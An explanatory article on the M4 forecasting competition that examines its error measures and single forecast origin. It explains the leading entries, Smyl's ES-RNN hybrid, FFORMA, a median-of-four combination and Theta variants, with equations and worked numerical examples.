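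In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Tilmann Gneiting argued that anyone who asks for a point forecast should announce the scoring rule in advance or say which feature of the distribution they want. M4 announced its rule, and entrants used it. Petropoulos and Makridakis report that the makers of Forecast Pro, who came first on the weekly data, chose between forecasts with an indicator matched to the contest's error measure. Castle and colleagues forecast the logarithm of each series and converted back without the usual correction for the mean. This gives roughly the median, which suits M4's scores.

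These measures may not match what forecast users need. A company that adds up its product forecasts to get a total needs means, because the medians of skewed distributions don't add up to the median of the total. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* calls percentage errors, and potentially MASE, "inherently nonsensical" for judging forecasts of products and their totals together. *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) points out that in the extreme case of items that rarely sell, a forecast of zero will often have the lowest absolute error, though no shop could plan its stock that way. Timing can also matter less than the total. If a shop reorders every two months, a forecast that is 10 too high in one month and 10 too low in the next does no harm, but it gets the same MASE as one that is 10 too high in both. Makridakis and colleagues accept the general point and recommend measuring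 costs or profits directly where possible.

Kolassa's argument probably matters less for M4's own ranking than it does for such users. The contest had no intermittent series, and a typical yearly series has shocks of about 6% a year. Over six years, shocks of that size put the mean only about 1% above the median, far less than the usual forecast error. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between the rankings from different measures. But Robert Fildes, in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, calls M4's choice of measures "less satisfactory" than the rest of its design, because the results of earlier competitions always depended on the measure.

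These two views can both be right if the measures disagree mainly about methods that are nearly tied. Castle and colleagues built two such methods after the contest. THIMA.log extends a series at half its average past growth rate, with a small correction for the latest error, and Cardt adds THIMA.log to the forecasts that Card averages. On the yearly data, Cardt has the better sMAPE (13.50% against 13.55%), but THIMA.log has the better MASE (3.05 against 3.09). A 1% gap in OWA between two entries is therefore weak evidence that one is better, while a 10% gap is unlikely to come from the choice of measure.

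### One forecast origin per series

The forecast origin is the date from which a method forecasts. Each M4 series had only one origin, at the end of its training data. Under a rolling-origin design, entrants would have forecast the same series from several successive dates, and the organisers would have averaged the results.

The argument for rolling origins is that a method can suit one period and not the next. Castle and colleagues saw this in M3's yearly data, where THIMA.log had an sMAPE of 16.10% and a logarithmic version of Theta had 16.00%. When they dropped the last year and forecast from one year earlier, THIMA.log had the lower sMAPE, at 15.61% against 15.91%. Their M4 entry had the same problem. Like everyone else, they had to test it on the years just before the hidden ones, and the two periods turned out to be quite different. They had considered adding a Theta-like forecast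 to Card but decided against it, which they now call a mistake. Adding one after the contest cut the yearly sMAPE from 13.87% to 13.50%.

M4's size only partly protects its results from luck. Makridakis and colleagues argue that with 100,000 series it is practically impossible to win by making random choices. That many series should average out luck that differs from one series to the next, but not luck that thousands of them share, such as a boom that happens to favour methods with steep trends. M4's series end at different dates, which reduces this risk somewhat. But when Castle and colleagues moved the forecast origin on 10,000 artificial series with independent shocks, the scores were much steadier than on the real ones, probably because the real series share shocks.

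The organisers knew the argument for multiple time origins well. Makridakis, Fildes and two others had written a 1998 study whose practical conclusions included using them, according to *Commentaries on "generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"* (1998). Makridakis did raise practical objections before M4, but they concerned real-time forecasting, which rolling origins don't require. The organisers already held the outcomes and could have released them a few at a time.

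The 2021 review answers this version of the objection by arguing that rolling contests demand more work from entrants, who may have to adjust their models in every round. More of them drop out, and anyone who misses the early rounds can't join. The review also suggests that entrants could submit their code once and the organisers could run it from as many origins as they like. M4 nearly met the requirements for this, since most entrants supplied code and the organisers reproduced most of the methods. Makridakis and colleagues concede that a single window may not represent a whole series, and they list this as a drawback of M5, the competition that followed.

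## The winning hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network

Slawek Smyl's ES-RNN, a hybrid of exponential smoothing (ES) and a recurrent neural network (RNN), had the best overall OWA. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level and seasonal pattern of each series separately. A neural network trained on thousands of series then predicts how far each series will move from its level.

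In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) traces the design to his earlier experiments on the M3 data. His networks beat the classical statistical methods on M3's yearly series but not on its monthly ones. He had first removed the seasonal patterns from the monthly series with STL, a general-purpose decomposition procedure, and concluded that this hadn't worked well. His extensions of exponential smoothing were more accurate than his networks in every category of M3. For M4 he therefore built exponential smoothing into the network itself.

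### Level and seasonal factors

For a yearly series, the smoothing half of ES-RNN is just the level equation of simple exponential smoothing. Monthly series also need seasonal factors. Smyl took the Holt-Winters method, in which the seasonal pattern multiplies the level, and dropped its trend:

$$\ell_t = \alpha \frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta \frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

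Here $s_t$ is the factor for month $t$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the factors change from year to year. Suppose the level in November is 98, the December factor is 1.3, and December sales are 130. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new level is 0.5 × 130/1.3 + 0.5 × 98 = 99. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor for next December is 0.2 × 130/99 + 0.8 × 1.3, or about 1.303.

A yearly series thus has one parameter of its own, $\alpha$, while a monthly series has 14, which are the two smoothing coefficients and the twelve initial seasonal factors.

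### From a series to a forecast

The program slides a pair of adjacent windows along each series, one step at a time. The input window holds recent values, and the output window holds the values the network should predict from them. The network doesn't work on these values in raw form. The output window is always as long as the horizon. For monthly data, the input window covers at least twelve months. For yearly data, Smyl made it slightly shorter than the six-year horizon, as he explains in *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018), a post on Uber's website.

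At each step, the program divides every value in both windows by the last level in the input window. For monthly data it also divides each value by that month's seasonal factor. It then takes the logarithm. Consider a yearly series of 100, 104 and 110, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a first level of 100:

| Year | Value | Level | Value divided by 106 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.943 | −0.058 |
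| 2 | 104 | 102 | 0.981 | −0.019 |
| 3 | 110 | 106 | 1.038 | 0.037 |

The network receives the last column, together with a code for the domain of the series, such as finance or demographic. Suppose its output for the first year ahead is 0.05. To turn this into a forecast, the program reverses the steps: it takes the exponential and multiplies by the last level, which gives $e^{0.05} \times 106 \approx 111.4$. In general, the forecast for $k$ steps ahead is

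$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = \exp(\text{NN}_k)\;\ell_t\;s_{t+k}$$

where $\text{NN}_k$ is the network's $k$-th output and yearly series have no $s$. If every output were zero, the yearly forecast would be a flat line at the level, exactly as in simple exponential smoothing. The network's task is therefore to improve on a method that already works reasonably well.

Dividing by the latest level puts a company with sales of 100 and one with sales of 100 million on the same scale, so that one network can learn from both. It is more common to rescale each whole series to run from 0 to 1, but Smyl points out that this hides the strength of the trend. A series that grew from 100 to 110 would look much like one that grew from 100 to 200. In a series that has grown a lot, the early values would also shrink almost to nothing, and small inputs have little effect on training. Taking the logarithm limits the influence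 of outliers, since a value ten times the level enters as 2.3 rather than 10.

### Why the trend has no equation

Holt's method extends a straight line, and a damped trend bends that line in one fixed way. In the Uber post, Smyl argues that there is no particular reason for a trend to be linear, and that the main advantage of a linear trend is that it makes a model easy to fit. ES-RNN's network produces all six yearly forecasts at once, so their path can have any shape. If the first three outputs in the example were 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12, the forecasts would be 111.4, 116.0 and 119.5, and growth would slow each year.

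The network also estimates this path from many series. With a four-year input window, a yearly series of 13 observations contains only four complete pairs of input and output windows. But across 23,000 series, the network can learn how quickly growth usually fades after a few good years.

Smyl found that networks trained across many series, including recurrent ones, "average their responses too much", so their forecasts are not specific enough to each series. He addresses this by giving each series its own level and seasonal factors. These capture what is particular to the series, so the shared network has to learn only what different series have in common.

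### Fitting both halves together

Smyl rejects the simpler procedure of fitting the smoothing equations first, using them to clean the data, and then training a network on the result. He argues that a standard decomposition is designed to meet statistical criteria that only partly match the goal of accurate forecasts. Its estimates are also likely to be worst near the end of the series, the part that matters most for a forecast.

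ES-RNN instead fits the smoothing coefficients, initial seasonal factors and network weights together by stochastic gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the forecast error, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the example's next training value is 115. If the network's output stays at 0.05, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the level from 106 to about 107 and the forecast from 111.4 to 112.4. This reduces the error, so training would tend to raise $\alpha$ for this series. The full calculation also accounts for $\alpha$'s effect on the network's inputs.

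The training data therefore change during training. At every epoch, or pass through the series, the program recalculates all the levels and seasonal factors with the latest coefficients and prepares the windows again. A sigmoid function keeps the smoothing coefficients between 0 and 1, and an exponential keeps the initial seasonal factors positive.

Most neural network software of the time was designed to run one fixed set of calculations on all the data. Smyl's calculations differed partly from series to series because each series has its own coefficients. He therefore wrote the program in C++ with DyNet, a library that rebuilds the calculations for each series and works out the derivatives automatically.

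The joint fitting did not work perfectly in the winning version. After the contest, Smyl noticed that the smoothing coefficients were still changing in the last epochs because gradient descent had adjusted them in steps that were too small. When he tripled their learning rate, which sets the step size, they stabilized. Accuracy on the daily and weekly data, where ES-RNN had been weak, rose to the level of the best benchmarks. He doesn't say whether the change also helped on yearly or monthly data.

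In a later version of the hybrid, Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024, *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand*) let the network adjust the smoothing coefficients at each step, so the level can follow the data closely at some times and loosely at others. In the M4 version, each series keeps the same $\alpha$ throughout.

### The yearly and monthly networks

Both networks consist of LSTM layers followed by a linear layer that converts their state into one output per forecast step. The LSTMs are dilated, meaning that a layer with dilation $d$ uses its state from $d$ steps back instead of from the previous step. With a dilation of 12, a layer processing monthly data connects each month directly to the same month a year earlier, so the information doesn't have to pass through the eleven updates in between.

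The monthly network has four layers, with dilations of 1, 3, 6 and 12. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020), in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, write out the equations for a closely related network. In its upper three layers, the memory cell $c_t$ and the layer's output $h_t$ are

$$c_t = f_t \otimes c_{t-d} + i_t \otimes g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \otimes \left(\tanh(c_t) + h_t^{\text{below}}\right)$$

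The symbol $\otimes$ means element-wise multiplication. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i_t$ how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and $o_t$ how much to pass on. Adding $h_t^{\text{below}}$, the output of the layer below, creates a shortcut called a residual connection. This makes a deep stack easier to train because the layer only has to learn a correction to its input.

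The yearly network has two layers. The first is an ordinary LSTM, and the second uses attention. A small additional network assigns weights to the last six states, and the second layer uses their weighted average instead of the state from a fixed number of steps back. This suits data without a calendar pattern, since no particular number of years back is always the most relevant. But attention slows the calculations considerably, and Smyl says only that it "occasionally appeared best".

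These are the settings that he lists for point forecasts:

| Setting | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers | 2, with attention | 4, with residual connections |
| Dilations | 1, 6 | 1, 3, 6, 12 |
| Numbers in each LSTM state | 30 | 50 |
| Longest history used | 72 observations | 272 observations |
| Training epochs | 12 | 10 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Quantile in the loss | 0.50 | 0.49 |
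| Weight of the level penalty | 0 | 50 |
| Models trained together | 5, of which the best 4 forecast each series | 2, each on half of the series |

Most of the monthly model's parameters are local to individual series, which may be surprising for a method usually described as a neural network. The 48,000 monthly series have 14 parameters each, or 672,000 in total, while the network they share has roughly 75,000 weights by the standard formula for LSTMs.

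Smyl chose the settings by what he calls a combination of reasoning, intuition and backtesting. His backtests withheld the last 18 months of each monthly series and the last six years of each yearly series. He also used the backtests to decide when to stop training. In the few cases where he withheld two such periods, their results agreed closely.

### The training loss and the level penalty

Since the network's inputs and targets are already on a common scale, Smyl first trained it on the plain absolute error, which he considered close enough to sMAPE and MASE. In backtests the forecasts tended to be too high. He corrected this by switching to the quantile loss with a quantile $\tau$ slightly below one half:

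$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

In training, $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the scaled logarithms. With $\tau = 0.49$, the monthly setting, the loss is 0.049 for a forecast that is 0.10 too low and 0.051 for one that is 0.10 too high. Training therefore pushes forecasts slightly below the median. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, this lowers forecasts by only about 0.25%. The quarterly setting of 0.45 would lower them by about 1.3%.

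Smyl suspects that the upward bias came from training on logarithms while the contest measured errors on the original scale, but that can't be the whole explanation. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of values, so a network that correctly predicts the median of the logarithms also gives the correct median on the original scale. The yearly model used logarithms too, yet Smyl left its quantile at 0.50.

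The monthly loss has a second part, which penalises uneven growth in the level. Let $d_t = \log(\ell_{t+1}/\ell_t)$ be the growth of the level from one month to the next. The penalty is the average of $(d_{t+1}-d_t)^2$ over the series, multiplied by 50. It is zero for a level that grows by a steady 1% a month and about 0.18 for one that alternately rises and falls by 3%. By comparison, a typical forecast error of 10% adds about 0.05 to the loss.

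Without this penalty, the level can follow the seasonal pattern that the seasonal factors should capture, and the network may then fit accidental patterns in what remains. According to Smyl, the network concentrated on the trend when the level was smooth. He thinks he might not have won without the penalty, though changing its weight by half would have made little difference. The weight is zero for yearly series because they have no seasonal pattern to separate from the level.

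### Averaging the forecasts

Smyl produced each submitted forecast by averaging at three levels. First, he averaged the forecasts from the last four or five epochs of training. Gradient descent estimates each step from only a few series, so the weights keep moving around a good solution, and the averaging smooths out this movement.

The second level covers models trained on different sets of series. For monthly data, Smyl split the series at random into two halves and trained a separate model on each. For yearly data, he used what he calls an ensemble of specialists. It starts with five models, each trained on a random part of the series. After each round of training, the program measures how well every model fits every series, assigns each series to the four models that fit it best, and retrains the models on their new sets. The final forecast for a series averages the forecasts of its four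 models. Each model trains on four fifths of the series on average, so the specialisation is mild.

The third level repeats the whole procedure from new random starting weights. Backtests showed no gain beyond six to nine runs. Each monthly forecast is therefore an average of roughly 24 to 45 forecasts, and each yearly forecast is an average of roughly 96 to 180.

### Which parts mattered

Smyl describes the effects of changing some parts of the model but gives no error figures for these changes. Ordinary LSTMs did slightly worse than dilated ones, and he says that replacing the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one would have reduced accuracy more. Using states with more than about 30 numbers did not improve accuracy. In his earlier work, the ensemble of specialists had improved accuracy by about 3% on M3's monthly data, but the benefit varied with the data and the models. He tried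 both kinds of ensemble on the yearly data and chose specialists for the daily, weekly and hourly data without testing the alternative.

He also admits that he probably fitted the architecture too closely to his backtests, and says that a simpler monthly network, with no residual connections inside its layers, would "almost certainly work well" too. *N-BEATS* (2019), the paper that introduced a purely neural competitor, describes ES-RNN as hand-crafted for each M4 horizon and therefore hard to apply to other data. Smyl's admission supports part of this criticism, and he did build twelve models, one for point forecasts and one for prediction intervals at each frequency. But he used the same arrangement of two blocks of two dilated layers for quarterly, daily and hourly data, and says that it also works well outside M4, so a forecaster with new data could start from it.

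Smyl's account includes no controlled ablation of the central idea, the joint fitting of smoothing and network. Such a test would remove only that part, keep everything else fixed and compare the errors. The account also does not separate the benefit of exponential smoothing from that of training across series or averaging dozens of forecasts. His difficulties with M3's monthly data suggest that the treatment of seasonality was important, but his M4 network also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

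Two later pieces of work offer indirect evidence of how much the ensembling helped. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pytorch Implementation of the ES-RNN* is a rewritten version without it. Its OWA is 0.785 on yearly data and 0.872 on monthly data, compared with 0.778 and 0.836 for Smyl's original. If ensembling accounts for the whole difference, it reduced the error by about 1% on yearly series and 4% on monthly ones. But the new code may also differ in other ways. For instance, the yearly example in its documentation uses a state of 40 numbers instead of 30 and 25 epochs instead of 12.

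Dudek and colleagues tested a version of the monthly model on electricity demand in 35 European countries. The hybrid had an average percentage error of 4.48%, compared with about 5% for automatic exponential smoothing and 6.11% for an ordinary LSTM. We would expect this ranking if the combination helps, but the researchers left most of the ordinary LSTM's settings at their defaults, so part of its larger error may be due to less careful tuning. Four simpler models did slightly better than the hybrid, with errors between 4.37% and 4.47%. These models forecast by finding similar patterns in the past and used exponential smoothing to predict the level and spread of the next year's values. With only 35 series, a network has little opportunity to learn across series, which is supposed to be one of ES-RNN's main strengths.

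### Computing time

When the organisers reran the entries on standard hardware, the simplest forecast, which repeats the last value, took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series. ES-RNN took about six days and the runner-up took 32 days, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). On a different machine with 16 virtual processors, ES-RNN took 55 hours and the runner-up took 213 hours. Ensembling accounts for much of ES-RNN's running time because it requires six to nine runs instead of one.

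The original 2018 program was also slow because it ran on ordinary processors and handled the series one at a time. A later version, Fast ES-RNN, stores the parameters of many series in arrays and updates them together on a graphics processor. This made training up to 322 times faster, depending on how many series it processed at once, with similar accuracy.

ES-RNN's M4 forecasts are public, so researchers can use it as a benchmark without training it. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) did this, and ES-RNN had the lowest OWA of the methods the paper compared.

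## Weighted combinations and simple statistical entries

The runner-up, FFORMA, ran nine existing methods on each series and learned how to weight their forecasts. The sixth-placed entry took the median of the forecasts from four existing methods, and the eighth-placed entry was a variant of Theta, the method that won M3.

### Why averaging lowers error

Suppose the next two values of a series turn out to be 120 and 130. Method A forecasts too high and method B too low:

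| | Forecasts | Errors | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 126, 138 | +6, +8 | 7 | 50 |
| Method B | 116, 126 | −4, −4 | 4 | 16 |
| Average of A and B | 121, 132 | +1, +2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The errors partly cancel, so the average forecast is more accurate than either method. If A had instead been too low by 6 and 8, nothing would have cancelled, and the average forecast would have had a mean absolute error of 5.5, halfway between the two methods and worse than B. The average forecast's error is therefore never larger than the mean of the methods' errors, but it can be larger than the best method's error. Averaging is still a good choice for a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which method will be best.

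Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, give the general rule for squared errors. If method $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{comb}} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{MSE}_i - \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j D_{ij}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the mean squared difference between the forecasts of methods $i$ and $j$. In the table, the forecasts differ by 10 and 12, so $D$ is 122. The formula gives 33 − 0.25 × 122 = 2.5, as it should.

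Kang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse pool of methods improves accuracy, but this is true only if the individual methods' errors stay the same. For example, adding a method that always forecasts 1,000 would make the pool far more diverse but would make the average forecast much less accurate.

The gains are usually much smaller than in this example because methods tend to make the same mistakes. If none of them predicts a recession, all their forecasts will be too high. When two methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the typical error by only about 5%.

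A plain average of forecasts is often more accurate than a weighted one, even though giving better methods more weight should help. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that weights estimated from past data are unstable, and that the choice of weights hardly matters when the forecasts are nearly identical. FFORMA addresses the instability by learning its weights from the whole M4 collection rather than from the short history of a single series.

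### FFORMA step by step

FFORMA stands for feature-based forecast model averaging. Its four authors include Rob Hyndman. The lead author describes the procedure in detail in Montero-Manso (2018), *Methodology*.

The program first creates training examples. It removes the last observations of each M4 series, normally as many as the forecast horizon, and treats them as the future. This leaves only seven observations in the shortest yearly series.

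The program then describes each shortened series by 42 features. They include its length, its spectral entropy, several autocorrelations, and the smoothing parameters that exponential smoothing would choose for it. The strength of the trend, for instance, is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{Var}(r_t)}{\text{Var}(z_t)}\right)$$

where $z_t$ is the seasonally adjusted series and $r_t$ is what remains after the program also removes the trend. If the remainder has a tenth of the variance, the strength is 0.9.

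Next, the program fits a pool of standard methods to each shortened series and measures their errors on the removed values. Published accounts disagree about the size of the pool, but Montero-Manso's own description lists nine methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | ARIMA model with an automatic search for the best form |
| ETS | Exponential smoothing with an automatic choice of form |
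| NNETAR | Small neural network that uses the recent values of the series |
| TBATS | Exponential smoothing with wave-shaped seasonal terms and a model of the remaining errors |
| STLM-AR | Autoregression on the seasonally adjusted series |
| Random walk with drift | Last value plus the average past change per step |
| Theta | Average of a straight-line fit and a form of simple smoothing |
| Naive | Last value repeated |
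| Seasonal naive | Value from the same season one cycle earlier |

On yearly data the last two are identical, leaving eight distinct forecasts. One of the nine is a neural network, so the pool isn't purely statistical, though FFORMA fits the network separately to each series.

The program now has 42 features and nine errors for every series, and it trains gradient-boosted decision trees to turn the features into weights. A decision tree sorts series into groups by asking questions such as whether the trend is stronger than 0.8. Boosting adds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the output of the earlier ones. For a series with features $f_n$, the trees produce a number $y_m(f_n)$ for each method $m$. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

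$$w_m(f_n) = \frac{e^{\,y_m(f_n)}}{\sum_k e^{\,y_k(f_n)}}$$

With only three methods and outputs of 1, 0 and −1, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the methods forecast 120, 110 and 100, the combined forecast would be about 115.8.

Training looks for the trees that minimise the weighted error over all series, where $\text{OWA}_{nm}$ is the error of method $m$ on series $n$:

$$L = \sum_n \sum_m w_m(f_n)\,\text{OWA}_{nm}$$

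The slope of this loss shows how training changes the weights. For one series $n$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial y_m} = w_m\left(\text{OWA}_{nm} - \sum_k w_k\,\text{OWA}_{nk}\right)$$

The term in brackets is negative for a method that did better on the series than the current weighted average. Training then raises that method's output, which increases its weight on series with similar features. The final model used 94 rounds of boosting and trees up to 14 splits deep. Montero-Manso chose settings that scored almost as well as the best in cross-validation but were less likely to overfit.

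To produce the real forecasts, the program recalculates the features on the complete series, runs the nine methods again and averages their forecasts with the weights from the trees. Each series has the same weights at every horizon. The program then replaces any negative forecast with zero because M4 has no negative values.

### What the loss leaves out

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as minimising the loss of the weighted combination. However, its formula and the entry's code, *ensemble_classifier*, use the weighted average of the methods' individual errors, which ignores how errors in opposite directions cancel when forecasts are combined. In the example with methods A and B, equal weights would have a loss of 5.5 (in absolute error) and B alone a loss of 4, so training would favour B, even though the equal-weight forecast has an error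 of only 1.5.

The features leave a lot of uncertainty about which method is best, so FFORMA's weights stay spread out and some errors cancel. If the features always identified the best method, training would put nearly all the weight on it. Montero-Manso interprets the weights as probabilities, so the loss is the expected error from picking one method at random with those probabilities.

Montero-Manso and colleagues report that FFORMA did better than a simple combination and each of the popular individual methods. But later work suggests that its particular features and weights were not essential. *FFORMPP* (2019) used features only to predict which four models would have the lowest errors on a series, then took the median of their forecasts. Its MASE over all of M4 was 1.57, compared with 1.54 for FFORMA, and the two were almost level on yearly and monthly data. Kang and colleagues replaced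 the 42 features with measures of how much the methods' forecasts differ, and report similar accuracy. They had worried that features calculated from short histories would be unreliable, a reasonable concern when some series have only seven training values.

Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, beat FFORMA on M4 with automatically generated features and a more diverse pool of forecasting methods. They had the advantage of working after the M4 outcomes were public, while FFORMA was submitted before.

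Evidence from outside M4 supports learning how to combine forecasts. *Multi-Layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* compared 33 ensemble models on 50 real datasets and found that learned combinations consistently improved accuracy, though no single way of learning them was best on every dataset.

### The median of four models

Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, describe the sixth-placed entry. They ran four models on each series with existing software and default settings, and took the median of the four forecasts for each step ahead. Two of the models, ETS and ARIMA, were also in FFORMA's pool. The third, complex exponential smoothing (CES), can move gradually between a flat forecast and a trend, so the user doesn't have to choose between them. The fourth, the dynamic optimised Theta model (DOTM), is a more flexible version of Theta.

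The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. If the models forecast 104, 106, 109 and 130, the median is 107.5 and the mean is 112.3. The median does not depend on how extreme the outlying forecast is, which helps if one model is badly wrong.

Petropoulos and Svetunkov calculated how much higher the sMAPE would have been with each model alone, or with the mean in place of the median:

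| Alternative | Yearly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS alone | +12.3% | +5.2% | +7.1% |
| CES alone | +10.8% | +6.7% | +8.5% |
| ARIMA alone | +11.0% | +4.6% | +6.7% |
| DOTM alone | +0.1% | +3.6% | +2.6% |
| Mean of the four | +0.9% | −0.3% | +0.3% |

On monthly data the median beat all four models, as we would expect if their errors partly cancel. On yearly data it tied with DOTM, the best of the four. This is still a good result, because the other three models had errors more than 10% higher and taking the median doesn't require knowing which model is best.

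Petropoulos and Svetunkov attribute their success to combining forecasts, using diverse models and taking the median. The table gives little support for crediting the median on yearly and monthly data, where the mean would have done about as well. The median mattered much more on the 414 hourly series, where CES had an sMAPE more than twice that of the combination and using the mean would have raised the error by 16%.

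The entry was only slightly less accurate than FFORMA and needed little computing time. On an ordinary computer, it took between two and four and a half seconds per monthly series, compared with less than one second for ETS alone.

### Theta and the Box-Cox transformation

The Theta method first removes any seasonal pattern and fits a straight line to the series. It then creates a second version of the series in which every deviation from that line is twice as large. Here is the yearly series that illustrated exponential smoothing earlier:

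| Year | Value | Straight line | Deviations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 108 | 106.8 | 109.2 |
| 3 | 112 | 113.2 | 110.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 119.6 | 120.4 |

Theta extends the straight line and forecasts the last column with simple exponential smoothing. The line rises by 6.4 a year, to 126.0 in year 5 and 158.0 in year 10. With a smoothing parameter of 0.5, the smoothed forecast is flat at 114.0. Theta averages the two forecasts, giving 120.0 in year 5 and 136.0 in year 10.

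Theta averages a forecast that rises by 6.4 a year with one that stays flat, so its own forecast rises by 3.2 a year, half the fitted trend. Its six-year forecast lies between those of damped smoothing (129.6) and Holt's method (148.5). DOTM, the version of Theta in the sixth-placed entry, sets how much to magnify the deviations separately for each series.

Legaki and Koutsouri, of the National Technical University of Athens, entered Theta with one addition, a Box-Cox transformation. They came eighth overall and did especially well on yearly data. As Castle and colleagues describe it, the entry transforms the seasonally adjusted series before applying Theta:

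$$y_t(\lambda) = \frac{y_t^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the transformation only subtracts 1 from each value, and with $\lambda = 0$ it takes the logarithm. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the values 100, 121 and 144 become 18, 20 and 22, which lie on a straight line and so suit a method that fits one. Reversing the transformation puts the forecasts back on the original scale.

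This matters most for series that grow by a percentage each year. A series that starts at 100 and grows by 6% a year reaches 482 at its 28th annual observation. A straight line fitted to these values rises by only about 14 a year, because it averages the small early increases with the large recent ones. Theta halves that slope, so its forecast initially grows by just 1.4% a year. The logarithms of the series lie exactly on a straight line, and halving the slope of that line leaves growth of about 3% a year.

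When Castle and colleagues estimated the best $\lambda$ for each M4 series, most of the estimates were close to 0 or 1. They therefore switched to a simple rule for deciding whether to use logarithms or the original values. Under this rule, they used logarithms for about 97% of the yearly series and 98% of the monthly ones. On M3 data, adding the rule to Theta reduced sMAPE from 16.72% to 16.00% for yearly series and from 13.91% to 13.57% for monthly ones. The gain may be larger for yearly series because their forecasts extend the trend over a much longer time.

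### Why half a trend works

Castle and colleagues designed THIMA, the trend-halved integrated moving average model, to find out why Theta does well. It has three steps. The first is to calculate the average past change $\bar{\tau}$ and subtract half of it from every change. The second is to fit a model with a single parameter $\theta$ to the result:

$$\Delta y_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\tau} = \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

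The third is to extend the series from its last value:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\tau}\,h + \theta\,\varepsilon_T$$

The last term corrects for the latest forecast error. In THIMA.log, the version that normally uses logarithms, suppose the final value was 4% higher than the model predicted and $\theta$ is −0.3. Every forecast then starts from a level about 1.2% below the final value, which treats part of the error as temporary. Simple exponential smoothing makes the same kind of correction.

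Halving the trend is a compromise between the risk of extending a trend that stops and the risk of ignoring one that continues. Suppose a series has grown by 6% a year, and its future growth is equally likely to be 6%, 3% or zero. Extending the full trend or none of it gives an average error of 3 percentage points a year, while extending half of it gives an average error of 2. Past growth is also partly luck, and the fastest-growing series have probably had the most luck, so their growth will tend to slow.

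The benefit increases with the horizon. When Castle and colleagues withheld the last year of M4's yearly training data, THIMA.log had an sMAPE 4% lower than Naive2's. When they withheld the last six years, it was 25% lower. Theta without logarithms equalled Naive2 over one year and was 12% better over six.

Logarithms explain part of THIMA.log's lead over Theta. In artificial yearly series with average growth of 1%, THIMA.log had an sMAPE of 13.0% and Theta 13.6%. With average growth of 5%, the figures were 16.6% and 22.4%. Castle and colleagues admit that the damping factor of one half is arbitrary, and they don't test others, so their results support damping in general more than that amount of it.

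### Card, the Oxford entry

Card, the method the Oxford team submitted, averages two simple forecasts with equal weights and then calibrates the result. One forecast, called Delta, extends the average past growth after removing the largest changes and damping the rest. The other, Rho, predicts each value from the one before it, and switches to a model of changes with a damped average if necessary. Calibration treats the averaged forecasts as if they were real observations, fits a richer model to the whole series, and uses that model's fitted values as the final forecasts. On yearly data the average of Delta and Rho only matched the better of the two, while on monthly data it clearly beat both. Calibration made little difference to yearly forecasts but improved seasonal ones. THIMA.log equalled the submitted version of Card with an overall OWA of 0.865, although it was less accurate on monthly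 data.

### Which methods learn across series

FFORMA is the only one of these methods with a global part. It trains its trees on all the series together but fits the nine methods in its pool to each series separately. The median of four models, both versions of Theta, THIMA and Card are all local.

Their designers could still use the collection to choose the settings. For example, the Oxford team's rule for when to take logarithms includes a factor of 1.3 that favours taking them, which the team picked because it improved the forecasts. Petropoulos and Svetunkov did much less tuning, since they left every model on its default settings. Those defaults minimise the one-step-ahead squared error, and Petropoulos and Svetunkov suggest that fitting the models to M4's own error measure might have made their entry more accurate.

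## Who won on yearly and on monthly data

ES-RNN won M4 overall and beat both FFORMA and the best pure machine learning entry on yearly and on monthly data. Its lead over the best statistical entry was narrow on yearly data but wide on monthly data. The organisers did not include this difference in their announced findings, which cover the 100,000 series as a whole.

### The organisers' five findings

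University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* lists five major findings:

1. Combinations did best. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods.
2. The biggest surprise was Smyl's hybrid, which had both the most accurate point forecasts and the most precise prediction intervals.
3. The runner-up was a combination whose weights came from a machine learning algorithm.
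4. The two leading methods were also remarkably good at setting 95% intervals.
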